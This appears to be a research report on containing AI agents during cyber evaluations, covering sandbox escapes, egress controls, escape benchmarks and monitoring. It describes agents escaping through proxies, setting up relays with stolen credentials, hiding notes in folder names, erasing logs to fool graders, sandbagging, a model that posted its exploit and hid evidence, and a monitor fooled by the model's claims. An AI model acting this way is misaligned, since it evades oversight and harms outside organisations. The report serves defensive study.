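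OpenAI is now restricting outbound access across its research clusters to a tightly controlled list of destinations. It is also limiting other paths, including those through cloud infrastructure and private network links. A tester who checked only the main internet connection would miss these paths. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a connection, although the agent then got around them. This is one of the few public records of such controls working against a hostile agent.

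### Permitted services

Before the incident, the package proxy and a web cache could give OpenAI's containers access to outside material, depending on the task. The cache let some workloads fetch internet content under centrally enforced rules. On 26 May, agents in a workload unrelated to the July breach used the cache, together with credentials that other people had exposed publicly, to set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. Within about five minutes they were sending a web search through it. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the breach Hugging Face announced.

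The cache seems to have worked as its rules allowed, but those rules let agents send changes to an outside website as well as read from it, which was enough to create a new route. A safety case that listed "web cache, centrally controlled" as a permitted service would have been accurate but missed the danger. The case needs to describe what an agent can do through the service, and whether the service returns only stored pages or also fetches live ones. Fetching a live page sends something to an outside server, whereas a request for a stored page stops at the cache.

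OpenAI's new design makes roughly this distinction. High-risk workloads may not access the internet directly or through another system ("transitive" access). They may use only a cached service, and only for specific workflows. Other research workloads may fetch live pages if OpenAI approves it case by case. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services so that none offers a less protected way around the boundary.

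Anthropic's rules for outside testers are stricter. By default, a test environment's only outside connection may be to the model's API, the interface through which software sends text to the model and gets its replies. This rules out a package proxy, so testers have to install whatever the agent will need beforehand. AISI's design can work without even the API connection, because Inspect runs outside the sandbox and passes commands in. But Inspect then links the sandbox to the outside. AISI foresees agents trying to attack Inspect's code from within the sandbox, and was still considering defences when it released the toolkit.

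Every design therefore leaves at least one service to examine, and the useful record is of the traffic leaving that service. A recording made next to OpenAI's containers would have shown them contacting the package proxy, as they were supposed to, but only a recording of the proxy's outgoing traffic would have shown where the requests went next.

### Credentials and production systems

A credential, such as a password or an API key, can give an agent access that the network rules were not designed to prevent. Anthropic requires outside testers to keep API keys out of the test environment. Testers can do this by having software outside the sandbox add the key to each request, so the agent can use the model's API without holding a key it could copy or share. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* recommends tightly limited permissions and short-lived credentials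 that the tester can revoke quickly.

Both rules address the credential that OpenAI's runs had shared. The company removed it from new workloads when it rebuilt the package proxy. According to OpenAI's timeline, however, on 9 July the rebuilt proxy issued new access tokens, valid for a year, to agents that had not identified themselves. The repair had some effect, since agents tried to use the proxy to become administrators again and failed. But an inventory of the credentials OpenAI had handed out would not have included these tokens, so the tester also has to check what credentials each service will issue, to whom and for how long.

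No inventory can cover the keys an agent picks up elsewhere, as agents did in several of the 2026 incidents. The tester has to rely on the network controls to protect against these keys. The claim that credentials are under control is therefore only as strong as the claim that the agent cannot connect to anything that would accept a stolen key.

Separating tests from production requires both kinds of control, because a test machine with no direct connection to a live system may still share an account or internal service with it. Anthropic says its training and evaluation workloads have typically run in sandboxes isolated from its production systems. Since April, it has retired shared internal services and required the remaining ones to verify each other's identity before communicating. It has also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold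 model weights or customer data.

OpenAI reports that its incident did not affect customer data or the operation of its products. This is decent evidence that customer data was separate from the research network, since the agents were inside that network and attacking whatever they could find. The evidence is less reassuring about the research network itself, where the agents read hundreds of secrets. Separation within one company also does not protect other organizations, such as Hugging Face, which the incident affected.

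### Virtual machines and the boundary around them

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Unlike containers, virtual machines don't share the host's kernel, so code can't easily escape through it. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation in August. Both companies also use their own models to look for weaknesses.

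While its evaluations were paused, Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic does not say how many it found, but the result suggests that wrong settings were a more common weakness in these tests than broken sandboxes. Testers with limited time might do well to check the settings first.

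A strong virtual machine is of little use if the code inside it can change the network rules outside. An agent that takes over a service may inherit that service's permission to edit a firewall. OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or opening new outbound paths. Testers can check such controls by logging in with the highest privileges an agent could plausibly gain and trying to change a rule. A failed attempt would support the claim that the controls hold for that account. It would not rule out a mistake by an authorized engineer, which is one reason Anthropic runs an automated review of changes to its infrastructure code before accepting them.

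OpenAI also puts high-risk workloads behind two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and an independent one in the cluster that hosts it. Each should limit where the agent can connect if the other fails. OpenAI has not published the details needed to tell whether the layers are independent in practice. If one administrator's account can change both, or if both make an exception for the same proxy, a single failure could defeat both. Testers could check this by switching off the sandbox's network rules inside a closed facility and seeing whether the cluster still blocks a test connection.

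OpenAI describes much of this redesign as work in progress and gives no results from testing it. The redesign supports the claim that OpenAI has understood what went wrong, but not yet the claim that an agent could not get out again.

### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

In August, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply wherever these organisations run cyber tests with their own sandboxes, harnesses or agents. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. Customers who use its models with the normal safeguards are exempt.

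The main requirements on containment are these:

- The evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model's API.
- Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation begins.
- Before starting, the partner has the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision.
- The partner confirms that each challenge is solvable in principle.
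- Every prompt states which targets and actions are in scope and where the network boundaries are.

The check before every evaluation is the most likely to have prevented the incidents at Irregular, provided that it included the target machines. Anthropic's published rules do not specify who must carry it out, what they must try, or whether the partner must send Anthropic the result. A partner could satisfy the wording by rereading a configuration file. A safety case would need to be more specific, because "we verified the configuration" could mean anything from a glance at a screen to a trace from every machine.

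Checking that a task is solvable removes one reason for an agent to look elsewhere. The best evidence would be a record of a person or program solving the task in the same environment the agent will use. But a target that works at the start may shut down later, as one did at Irregular, so testers need some way to detect during a long run that the task has become impossible.

Anthropic also wants partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, preferring "You should not access the internet" to "You do not have internet access." A statement about access may be false, as it was at Irregular, but the instruction applies either way. The wording matters for the model's conduct, but neither version blocks a connection, so neither belongs in a safety case as evidence that the network is closed.

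### What the Australian Signals Directorate asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026 for organisations that test AI models' hacking ability or prepare models for cyber defence. It focuses on tests in which the model can run code, holds credentials, has network access or runs with weakened safeguards. Its main audience is the senior leaders who authorise such tests, including chief information security officers.

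It starts with threat modelling, in which the organisation works out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. Done properly, this would produce the list of services and credentials that a containment case needs. Besides limits on credentials, the directorate wants testers to rehearse emergency shutdown, make sure operators can isolate systems, fix known vulnerabilities, and use what they learn from incidents to improve later tests.

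The directorate's guidance is broader and less specific than Anthropic's rules. Anthropic tells partners which single connection to allow, while the directorate tells leaders to find out which connections an agent could abuse. The directorate's approach suits organisations whose tests are very different from Anthropic's. An organisation could follow either document closely and still have to explain why its environment is safe enough.

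### When the settings drift

Evidence about a configuration starts to go out of date as soon as the configuration changes. Engineers open a port to fix a fault, copy an old template or add a machine. Each change may be reasonable, but over some months the changes add up to configuration drift, where the environment in use no longer matches the approved one.

A careful inspection at the start of a project is weak evidence that the controls still hold in a test two months later, because any change made since then could have opened a path to the internet by accident. In an invented example, each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, and a team makes 20 changes a day. After five weeks without a check, the chance that at least one change has opened a path is about 50 per cent.

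*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three established hazard analysis methods to an imagined coding agent at an AI developer. The analysis suggests that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually make safeguards less accurate and less independent of one another. The scenario is based on public documents, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does.

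Anthropic has described a real case of misconfiguration, though in training and not in a cyber evaluation. In spring 2026 it found that several misconfigurations had caused some training runs to reward a model for its written reasoning, which the company tries hard to avoid because it may teach a model to hide its thinking. The investigation revealed other problems from messy code that had built up over time. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults. Many of these faults had nothing to do with containment, so the figure doesn't show how many sandboxes leak. But the environments had been in use even though the company was already reviewing them automatically. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

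After the freeze, Anthropic required environments to meet an agreed specification, and every repaired environment had to pass review again before returning to training. For containment, Anthropic wants verification before every evaluation, Lu wants it after any change that could matter, and OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether controls still work. These approaches complement each other, because a check before the run can't detect changes made during it, and a check after each change depends on somebody noticing the change.

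### Who must show what to whom

When a developer hires an outside evaluator, the developer knows the model and the evaluator knows the network. Each therefore relies on facts that only the other can prove.

| Fact | Who can show it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines can reach the internet | Evaluator | Developer |
| Which safeguards are off, and how capable the model may be | Developer | Evaluator |
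| Whether a fictional target's name belongs to a real organisation | Evaluator | Developer, and whoever owns the name |
| What the model tried to do | Both, from separate logs | Both, and any outside investigator |

The companies are best placed to check each other on the last row. Anthropic found its first three incidents in its own transcripts, without needing Irregular's records. But to know whether the exercise was closed, Anthropic needed a full account of what the target machines did on the network. A transcript doesn't provide that, because it records the model's commands and the replies it received.

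The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026), an update to its general information security manual, recommends that an organisation keep its own log of everything a service provider does on its systems, prevent the provider from altering or deleting the log, and analyse it promptly. The update also recommends limiting the provider to approved tools, network addresses and times. These controls are for contractors who log in to a client's computers, whereas an AI evaluator mostly works on its own computers, but the same principle applies. A developer that relies on an evaluator's network should get a record of that network's traffic that the evaluator cannot edit, and the evaluator needs records that the model cannot edit.

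Sibenco rightly says in a commentary on the incidents that a company remains responsible for governing a function it outsources, but this doesn't settle who should have run the test connection. In the incidents at Irregular, each company could have thought that the other had run it. A safety case would have to name the company that ran it and attach the result.

Outsiders have even less evidence that the controls hold. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that developers' published frameworks can leave responsibilities and feedback loops that nobody outside the company can verify. Readers of Anthropic's rules can see what partners have promised but can't check whether a given partner kept that promise on a particular day.

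### Realism against isolation

The most serious objection to this isolation is that it may make the test underestimate what an agent can do. A human attacker can look up a manual or download a tool online when a first attempt fails. An agent without internet access may do worse in the test than it would in a criminal's hands. The developer might then release the model with safeguards that are too weak, and the closed test would have made the world less safe. AISI gave this as its reason for permitting open internet access in its cyber tests, and described the practice as common among frontier evaluators.

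AISI observed when it released its toolkit that testers can't easily predict which tools a model will need, so it is hard to meet the objection with a list of approved downloads. Any list written beforehand reflects the testers' idea of a good attack, and the test is partly meant to show whether the model can find a better one.

But internet access can also make a model look more capable than it is. An agent that copies a published answer, as OpenAI's agents tried to, gets the same score as one that works it out, and real targets don't come with published answers. Internet access therefore removes one source of error but adds another, so it may not make scores more accurate. Neither AISI's incident report nor Anthropic's rules give a figure for the size of either error.

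AISI now makes teams justify internet access. In August, it said it was building fine-grained controls into its simulated networks to keep as much realism as possible. By 1 October, when it announced that it could resume most evaluations, it had also added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Anthropic starts from no internet access and allows exceptions. When a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This position is now close to that of AISI, where a team has to show that the test needs the connection. Anthropic's rules also require the evaluator to show that it could stop the model in time, which is much harder to demonstrate because a single harmful request may take less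 than a second.

Testers who want a middle ground between an open connection and none can provide stored copies of websites, a large library of preinstalled tools, or simulated outside systems of the kind Lu describes. Each option gives the agent more to work with but adds a service that the safety case must cover. Testers who choose full isolation can still report the result honestly by describing it as what the model managed without outside help, and they can leave a margin for what an attacker with a browser might add.

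## Can testing or proof show that a model cannot break out?

A trial connection shows whether someone has left a path open, but not whether a capable model would escape through a flaw in the sandbox that nobody has noticed. To investigate this, a tester can have a model try to break out, or try to prove mathematically that the sandbox has no such flaw. Break-out tests are good at showing that a sandbox fails but much weaker at showing that it will hold. Proofs are far stronger, but so far they have covered only a small part of an AI test environment.

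### SandboxEscapeBench

AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, the main public test of whether a model can break out of a container, in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The model gets a command line inside a container and an instruction to read a file on the machine that hosts the container. That host is a virtual machine, so a model that gets out of the container is still inside a second sandbox. The builders put a known weakness into each container and left none they knew of in the virtual machine. The model is told to escape, but not which weakness the container has.

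This nested design protects the tester's own computers. It gives less protection to anyone else, because the agents had internet access, though no search tool.

There are 18 tasks. Four involve orchestration, the software that manages many containers. Eight involve the runtime, which starts each container and sets what it may do, and six involve the kernel. Some of the weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container far too many privileges. Others are documented flaws in old versions of software. A security expert rated the difficulty of each task, and two other experts who rated the tasks independently largely agreed.

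| Difficulty | Tasks | Typical weakness | Time a specialist would need | Best result in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Obvious or well-known misconfigurations | Under 30 minutes | Escape in nearly every run |
| 3 | 7 | A specific known flaw, or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% of runs |
| 4–5 | 5 | Complex flaws in the kernel, runtime or orchestration software | 30 minutes to 2 hours | No escapes |

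The first round tested nine models, with five runs per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-5 escaped in 50 per cent of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent (the paper also gives 56 per cent in one place), and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18 per cent.

During development, models also found four ways out that the builders had not planned. Two relied on default login details left on the virtual machine, and two on kernel flaws other than the intended one. For a safety case, this may be more informative than the scores, because security specialists had meant each container to have only one way out and had missed a second in some of them.

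The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added a similar number of percentage points. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so repeated attempts are cheap. The trend is an average over many weaknesses, and a model may make no progress on a particular one until the budget is large enough. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that finding no escapes at one budget does not prove there is no vulnerability.

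They also told the two best models which weakness to look for. With small budgets, this made both much faster. With larger budgets, Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, while GPT-5 hardly changed. Finding the flaw is evidently a large part of the work, and a newly published flaw or a note from another agent, like those on OpenAI's message board, would spare the model that part.

### How far the first results are out of date

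UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the first round, reported that no model had solved the hardest scenarios. Within about two months, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, had solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts.

Mythos Preview had a budget of 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original, so some of the gain came from the larger budget and not from greater ability. It failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 it had crashed the sandbox while attacking it. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 failed about twice as often, and crashes accounted for between 47 and 65 per cent of those failures. Marchand and colleagues reasonably count a crash as a failure, because in real use it would end the attack and attract attention, but such failures are little evidence that the sandbox can withstand an attack.

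The March success rates are no longer a sound basis for estimating what a current model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The model used previously unknown flaws, whereas SandboxEscapeBench includes only known ones. A browser's sandbox differs from a container, so the results aren't directly comparable.

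The benchmark is still useful for checking configurations, as Marchand and colleagues recommend. They advise developers to assume that an ordinary Docker container is not enough. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandbox software, distinguishes whether an agent can exploit an existing weakness, which SandboxEscapeBench measures, from how many weaknesses a sandbox has and how easily code inside can reach them. A tester needs to know both. In June 2026 there was no equivalent benchmark for stronger designs such as Firecracker, which runs each job in a very small virtual machine.

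### Setting a model on its own sandbox

Letting a model attack the sandbox that will hold it is a more direct test than a benchmark, which uses someone else's sandbox. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. If the target is thoroughly checked cryptographic software and the sandbox is an average Linux system, an agent may find it easier to leave the sandbox and read the answers than to find a flaw in the target.

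Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model first study the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the test, which has no internet access and ideally takes place inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants testers to probe at length because the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly test its research environments, including their shared services and configuration, and is working towards continuous testing. Neither company has published figures on how often its models escape.

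The most detailed public result comes from the security firm Trail of Bits, whose *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an engineer's attempt to contain GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, in the kind of virtual machine the engineer normally used as a sandbox. After about an hour, the model had written an attack that exploited a recently disclosed flaw and crashed the host. After the engineer updated the system, the model escaped through flaws that the software's developers had already fixed but that remained in the engineer's version of Linux. The engineer then rebuilt the virtual-machine software from the latest source code, but the model found several previously unknown flaws and escaped again, working for around 12 hours with very little help.

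The engineer counts all three as escapes, although the first crashed the machine before the model could read the flag. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the host ran an older version of Linux with some processor protections turned off, and the agent program started outside the virtual machine, where it might have cheated. Even so, the last escape came after the engineer had installed newer virtual-machine software than most testers would have. Against Firecracker, the model crashed the machine but did not get out, though the engineer thinks it might have with more time.

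*Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) describes a controlled exercise, made public in April, in which Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to break out of a hardened sandbox. The model succeeded, though Anthropic has not said how. It then emailed a researcher, posted its exploit on several public websites and tried to hide evidence of what it had done. A model asked to "stop and report" may therefore do neither, which is a good reason for the second sandbox and the missing internet connection.

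Nearly all these published results are successful attacks. Testers have less to write about when their model fails to break out, so the results don't show that sandboxes nearly always fail.

### What a failed escape leaves open

If a model attacks its sandbox for a weekend and fails to escape, the sandbox may be secure, or the model may have needed more time. An evaluation of 5,000 runs with 2.5 million tokens each uses 12.5 billion tokens, and one escape attempt of 100 million tokens is less than 1 per cent of that. Most agents in the evaluation will work on the assigned task, but some will get stuck and start probing the sandbox. OpenAI found that agents did this more the longer they worked.

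A model may also fail to escape because it did not try hard. On SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27 per cent of runs, against 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Their transcripts also suggest a simpler explanation, that GPT-5.2 made less effort. It used refusal language in about 46 per cent of its runs, and in 92 per cent of its failures it gave up before it had used its budget. From the scores alone, a reader might have concluded that the newer model was safer to hold in a container.

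Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when told to, could do badly on evaluations without alerting monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI does not report the model doing this unprompted. But the argument that a model is contained because it is unable to escape depends on the model doing its best in tests, so a safety case would need separate evidence of effort. If a model easily escapes from containers with planted weaknesses, it is trying in those runs, but it could still hold back against the real sandbox if it can tell them apart.

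When a model fails to break out during testing, the result also applies only to that model. Opus 4.5 never solved a task at the two hardest levels, but Mythos Preview, announced less than five months after Opus 4.5's release, solved them all. Testers can get some safety margin by having the strongest available model attack a sandbox meant for a weaker one, but there may be no stronger model to use when the sandbox is meant for a developer's newest model.

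### The rule of three

Even if the model tries its hardest every time, a finite number of clean runs can support only a limited claim. Suppose each run has the same probability p of an escape, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no escapes in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 5 per cent:

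(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 1,000 test runs without escaping, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on its escape rate at about 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 runs would include at least one escape more than 95 per cent of the time.

The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one escape in a later series of 5,000 runs, assuming the true rate equals the upper limit.

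| Clean runs | Upper limit on the escape rate | Chance of an escape in the next 5,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 39% |
| 70,500 | 1 in 23,500 | 19% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |

The fourth row corresponds to the Anthropic incidents, which affected six of 141,006 runs. To show that a new environment has a lower rate, a tester would need about 70,500 runs with no escapes. At a dollar each, these runs would be affordable for a large developer, but long runs with powerful models cost far more.

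Engineers met the same problem in aviation, where they would need far more testing. Regulators want catastrophic failures of critical aircraft systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software at such levels. Running several independently written versions of a program does not solve the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

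Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Under simple assumptions, someone who starts with no strong opinion and sees a system work for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of doing so for the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, 5,000 clean runs give roughly even odds that the next 5,000 will all be clean. Anyone who wants to claim much more needs other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design, and that evidence has to be very strong.

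AI testers who accept an escape rate of one in 100,000 runs have an easier target than aircraft makers. But Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning requires the tests to resemble later use, and this condition is harder for AI testers to meet because they keep changing the model, the tasks and the tools.

### Why a thousand runs may count as one

The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent trials. If all 1,000 runs use the same network configuration, any open path in it is present in every run, so the tester has examined that configuration only once.

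In the Anthropic incidents, for example, four of the six runs came from one exercise, and all six depended on the same mistaken belief that the test machines were offline. The risk was close to zero wherever the machines really were offline, and much higher in the exercises that combined an open connection with a target the model couldn't reach. Treating the six runs as independent chance events in 141,006 trials would wrongly suggest a small, steady risk per run.

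To estimate how often its configurations are wrong, a tester has to treat each configuration as one sample. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 50 has an open path, it would have to check about 150 and find no open path in any of them. Engineers would have to build these separately, because copies of one template share its mistakes. Common-cause failure can therefore weaken the evidence as well as the barriers.

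Runs can also affect one another directly. In OpenAI's tests, an agent that found a way out could tell the others, so the probability of an escape jumped after the first success. Testers could not have predicted that jump even from a thousand earlier runs without an escape. They can reduce this problem by starting each run in a fresh environment with no shared storage, which also makes the statistics more meaningful.

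### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof that a program never writes outside its own memory holds for every input, including those an attacker would choose, rather than just a sample. The best-known example in this field is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what a formal specification allows. The whole project took around 20 person-years, but automated tools have improved so much that this is a poor guide to the work required today.

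Later work extended the proof. For some processors, it now covers the compiled program as well as the C code. Researchers also proved that the kernel enforces isolation, so one program can't read or change another's data unless the configuration permits it. A containment case could rely on proof instead of on "our best model failed to break the kernel." Trail of Bits' engineer needed such a proof, since kernel flaws played a part in two of the three escapes.

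The safety case must support each of the proof's assumptions in some other way. The proof assumes that the processor behaves as the researchers modelled it. Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaw that became public in 2018, showed that real processors can leak data in ways such models leave out. Devices that can write directly to memory need separate controls. The proof also assumes that engineers set the permissions correctly, and it applies only to particular processors and kernel versions.

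That last assumption matters most here. If the exercises at Irregular had run on seL4 with a configuration that let the machines use the network, the kernel would have enforced that configuration and the models would still have reached the internet.

Most of a test environment also lies outside the proof. An agent in a cyber evaluation needs compilers, libraries and usually a full copy of Linux. seL4 can host Linux in a virtual machine, but nobody has proved Linux correct. The drivers, the network software, the package proxy and the connection to the model's API would also remain unverified. A verified kernel would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to take over the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, but it would not have closed their route through the proxy.

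*Mythos and the Unverified Cage* proposes the more limited step of checking the sandbox's own code with Z3, a program that tests logical formulas automatically, before anyone puts a model inside. It argues that developers run advanced models inside C and C++ code that nobody has formally verified. Checking the code would help with some of the flaws that models now find for themselves. The tester would still have to decide which properties to prove, and the check would not report an error if the tester left one out, such as "no permitted service forwards requests".

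### The confinement problem

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described a customer who gives private data to a program written by somebody else and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data on. Lampson called this the confinement problem. The program might save the data in a file, or hide it in something it is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services. It might also signal by making the computer alternate between busy and idle in a pattern that another program can observe. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, because nobody designed it to carry information.

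Under one of Lampson's rules, if a confined program calls another program that nobody has shown to be trustworthy, the second program must be confined too. The rule closely fits the events of 2026, in which OpenAI's package proxy broke it. The proxy was also a good place to hide messages. After OpenAI rebuilt it, agents there began writing notes to each other in folder names, which a control that inspected only file contents would have missed.

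Covert channels are hard to eliminate because programs that share a processor affect each other's timing. The isolation proof for seL4 does not cover timing. In the Trail of Bits experiment, the model tried to use processor flaws to read the host's memory, but the method was too unreliable to help.

These channels are a smaller threat to the public than an open network connection. An agent can't log in to a company's server by varying processor activity, and the pattern carries a message only if something outside is set up to detect it. But another run on the same hardware could detect it, which would let agents share discoveries even after the testers had removed every shared file.

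*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes pairing each agent's virtual machine with a second one that handles all its network and storage traffic. Hardware isolates the two from each other and from the host computer, so taking over the host would not give an agent another way out. Testers would have to trust less software, but they would still have to trust the processor, its modified firmware and the rules that the second virtual machine applies to each request.

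## What do monitoring, shutdown and the model's own restraint add?

Sandboxes and network controls support the claim that a model cannot affect anything outside the test. Monitoring and shutdown support a different claim, that if a model does get out, someone will notice and stop it before it does serious harm. A tester needs this second claim because nobody can show that a boundary has no undiscovered flaws. It holds only if the response is faster than the agent:

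time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm

The clock starts when the agent gets out, which may be long before anyone sees an alert.

### How fast a breach happens

According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 on 11 July, so responders had a little over three days to prevent the breach. The alert that led OpenAI to act came on 19 July, more than eight days after that first extraction, and responders took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

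Delays also occurred after detection. The responders who investigated the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, had the information they needed but let the run continue. At AISI, the delay came before the alert. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but some of the activity was already up to three days old.

The time available depends on which harm the tester wants to prevent:

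| Step in a 2026 incident | Time it took |
|---|---|
| From reaching the internet to the first data from a Hugging Face production server | About 76 hours |
| From the first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator control across several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| From publication of Mythos 5's malicious package to its removal, after 15 systems had installed it | About an hour |
| From obtaining Hugging Face production credentials to sharing them with other agents | 26 minutes |

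A team that could reliably stop a run within an hour of the first breach would have prevented the first two, but would probably have been too late for the other two. A safety case that claims staff would respond "in time" therefore has to specify the harm and how quickly an agent could cause it, and allow for newer models being faster.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff must therefore pause the activity if they are still unsure, much as a gap in a safety case counts against the developer. This rule would have required a pause on 27 June, when responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But the two limits together still allow an hour, plus the time the monitor takes to flag the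 activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when the people it pages don't respond.

### What the new monitors would have caught

Both companies have run their current monitors on records of the 2026 incidents. Several of these monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

| Monitor | When it acts | Result on the 2026 incidents |
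|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new live monitors | Before a flagged command runs | Reliably caught the behaviours |
| The cyber classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 | While the model is working | Would have blocked the first three incidents |
| The classifiers in Claude Code's "auto mode" | Before a dangerous action | Would have blocked two of the first three |
| Anthropic's new offline monitors | After the run, using the chain of thought | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |
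| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring | During the run, by paging staff | Would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI's "auto-review" model | Before a command that needs extra permissions | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |

The first row describes the most useful kind of monitor for containment. According to Anthropic's August post, its live classifier checks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly has internet access. It blocks the command before it runs, without waiting for a human decision, then ends the task and alerts a person. However, Anthropic built the classifier in response to these incidents, so it should be expected to catch them in a replay. The replay is much weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind of escape.

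The classifiers in the second row can't protect a cyber evaluation, because testers switch them off to let the model attack its target. OpenAI found that its production filters would have flagged its models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but they would also flag most honest attempts at the exercise. A monitor for these tests has to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anything else, so it needs a description of the exercise's scope. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to give their monitor this description and have it check the model's thinking, actions and network activity throughout the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

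OpenAI's claim about paging its staff is encouraging but limited. By the company's timeline, agents first ran commands inside a customer's application at the cloud provider Modal at 08:30 on 9 July, almost two days before they got data from Hugging Face's servers. A page 24 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have come about 20 hours too late for that customer. "More than a day" may mean considerably more, but the statement doesn't show that every outside organisation would have been safe. A page also doesn't guarantee that staff will stop a run. In June, the on-call staff looked at a genuine alert and let the run continue. In October 2026, METR reported finding gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

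False alarms affect how people respond to real ones. Anthropic's search in July found an incident in about one run in 23,500. Suppose a monitor never missed a real incident but wrongly flagged one run in 100. Staff would face about 235 false alarms for each real one, in transcripts where hacking is normal. They might well start to dismiss alerts, or keep pausing runs until someone raised the monitor's threshold. A safety case that relies on a monitor should report the monitor's false alarms as well as the incidents it caught.

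### A monitor that believed the model

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated claim that its surroundings were a simulation, and concluded that the model was doing no real harm. Anthropic calls this concerning and is working to make its offline monitoring more robust.

Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. The same biased reasoning led the model to continue and the monitor to overlook it, so the monitor added little protection when it was most needed. A network log would have recorded connections to the public internet regardless of how the model interpreted them.

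Reading the chain of thought can still be very useful. OpenAI found that the models in its incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders would not notice they had cheated. The models wrote about this very explicitly in their reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. This method easily catches a model that openly plans to deceive a grader, but Mythos 5 was harder to catch because what it wrote sounded innocent.

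Lu proposes "diverse supervisors" for a related reason. Several supervisors, who may be people or AI systems, assess a risky action before the agent takes it. They consider it from different perspectives and form their views before comparing them. Ordinary software then enforces the decision. Lu accepts that this takes time, computing power and human effort, and would have evaluators decide beforehand which actions need more than one opinion. Two supervisors that both rely on the agent's account of its situation could still make the same mistake.

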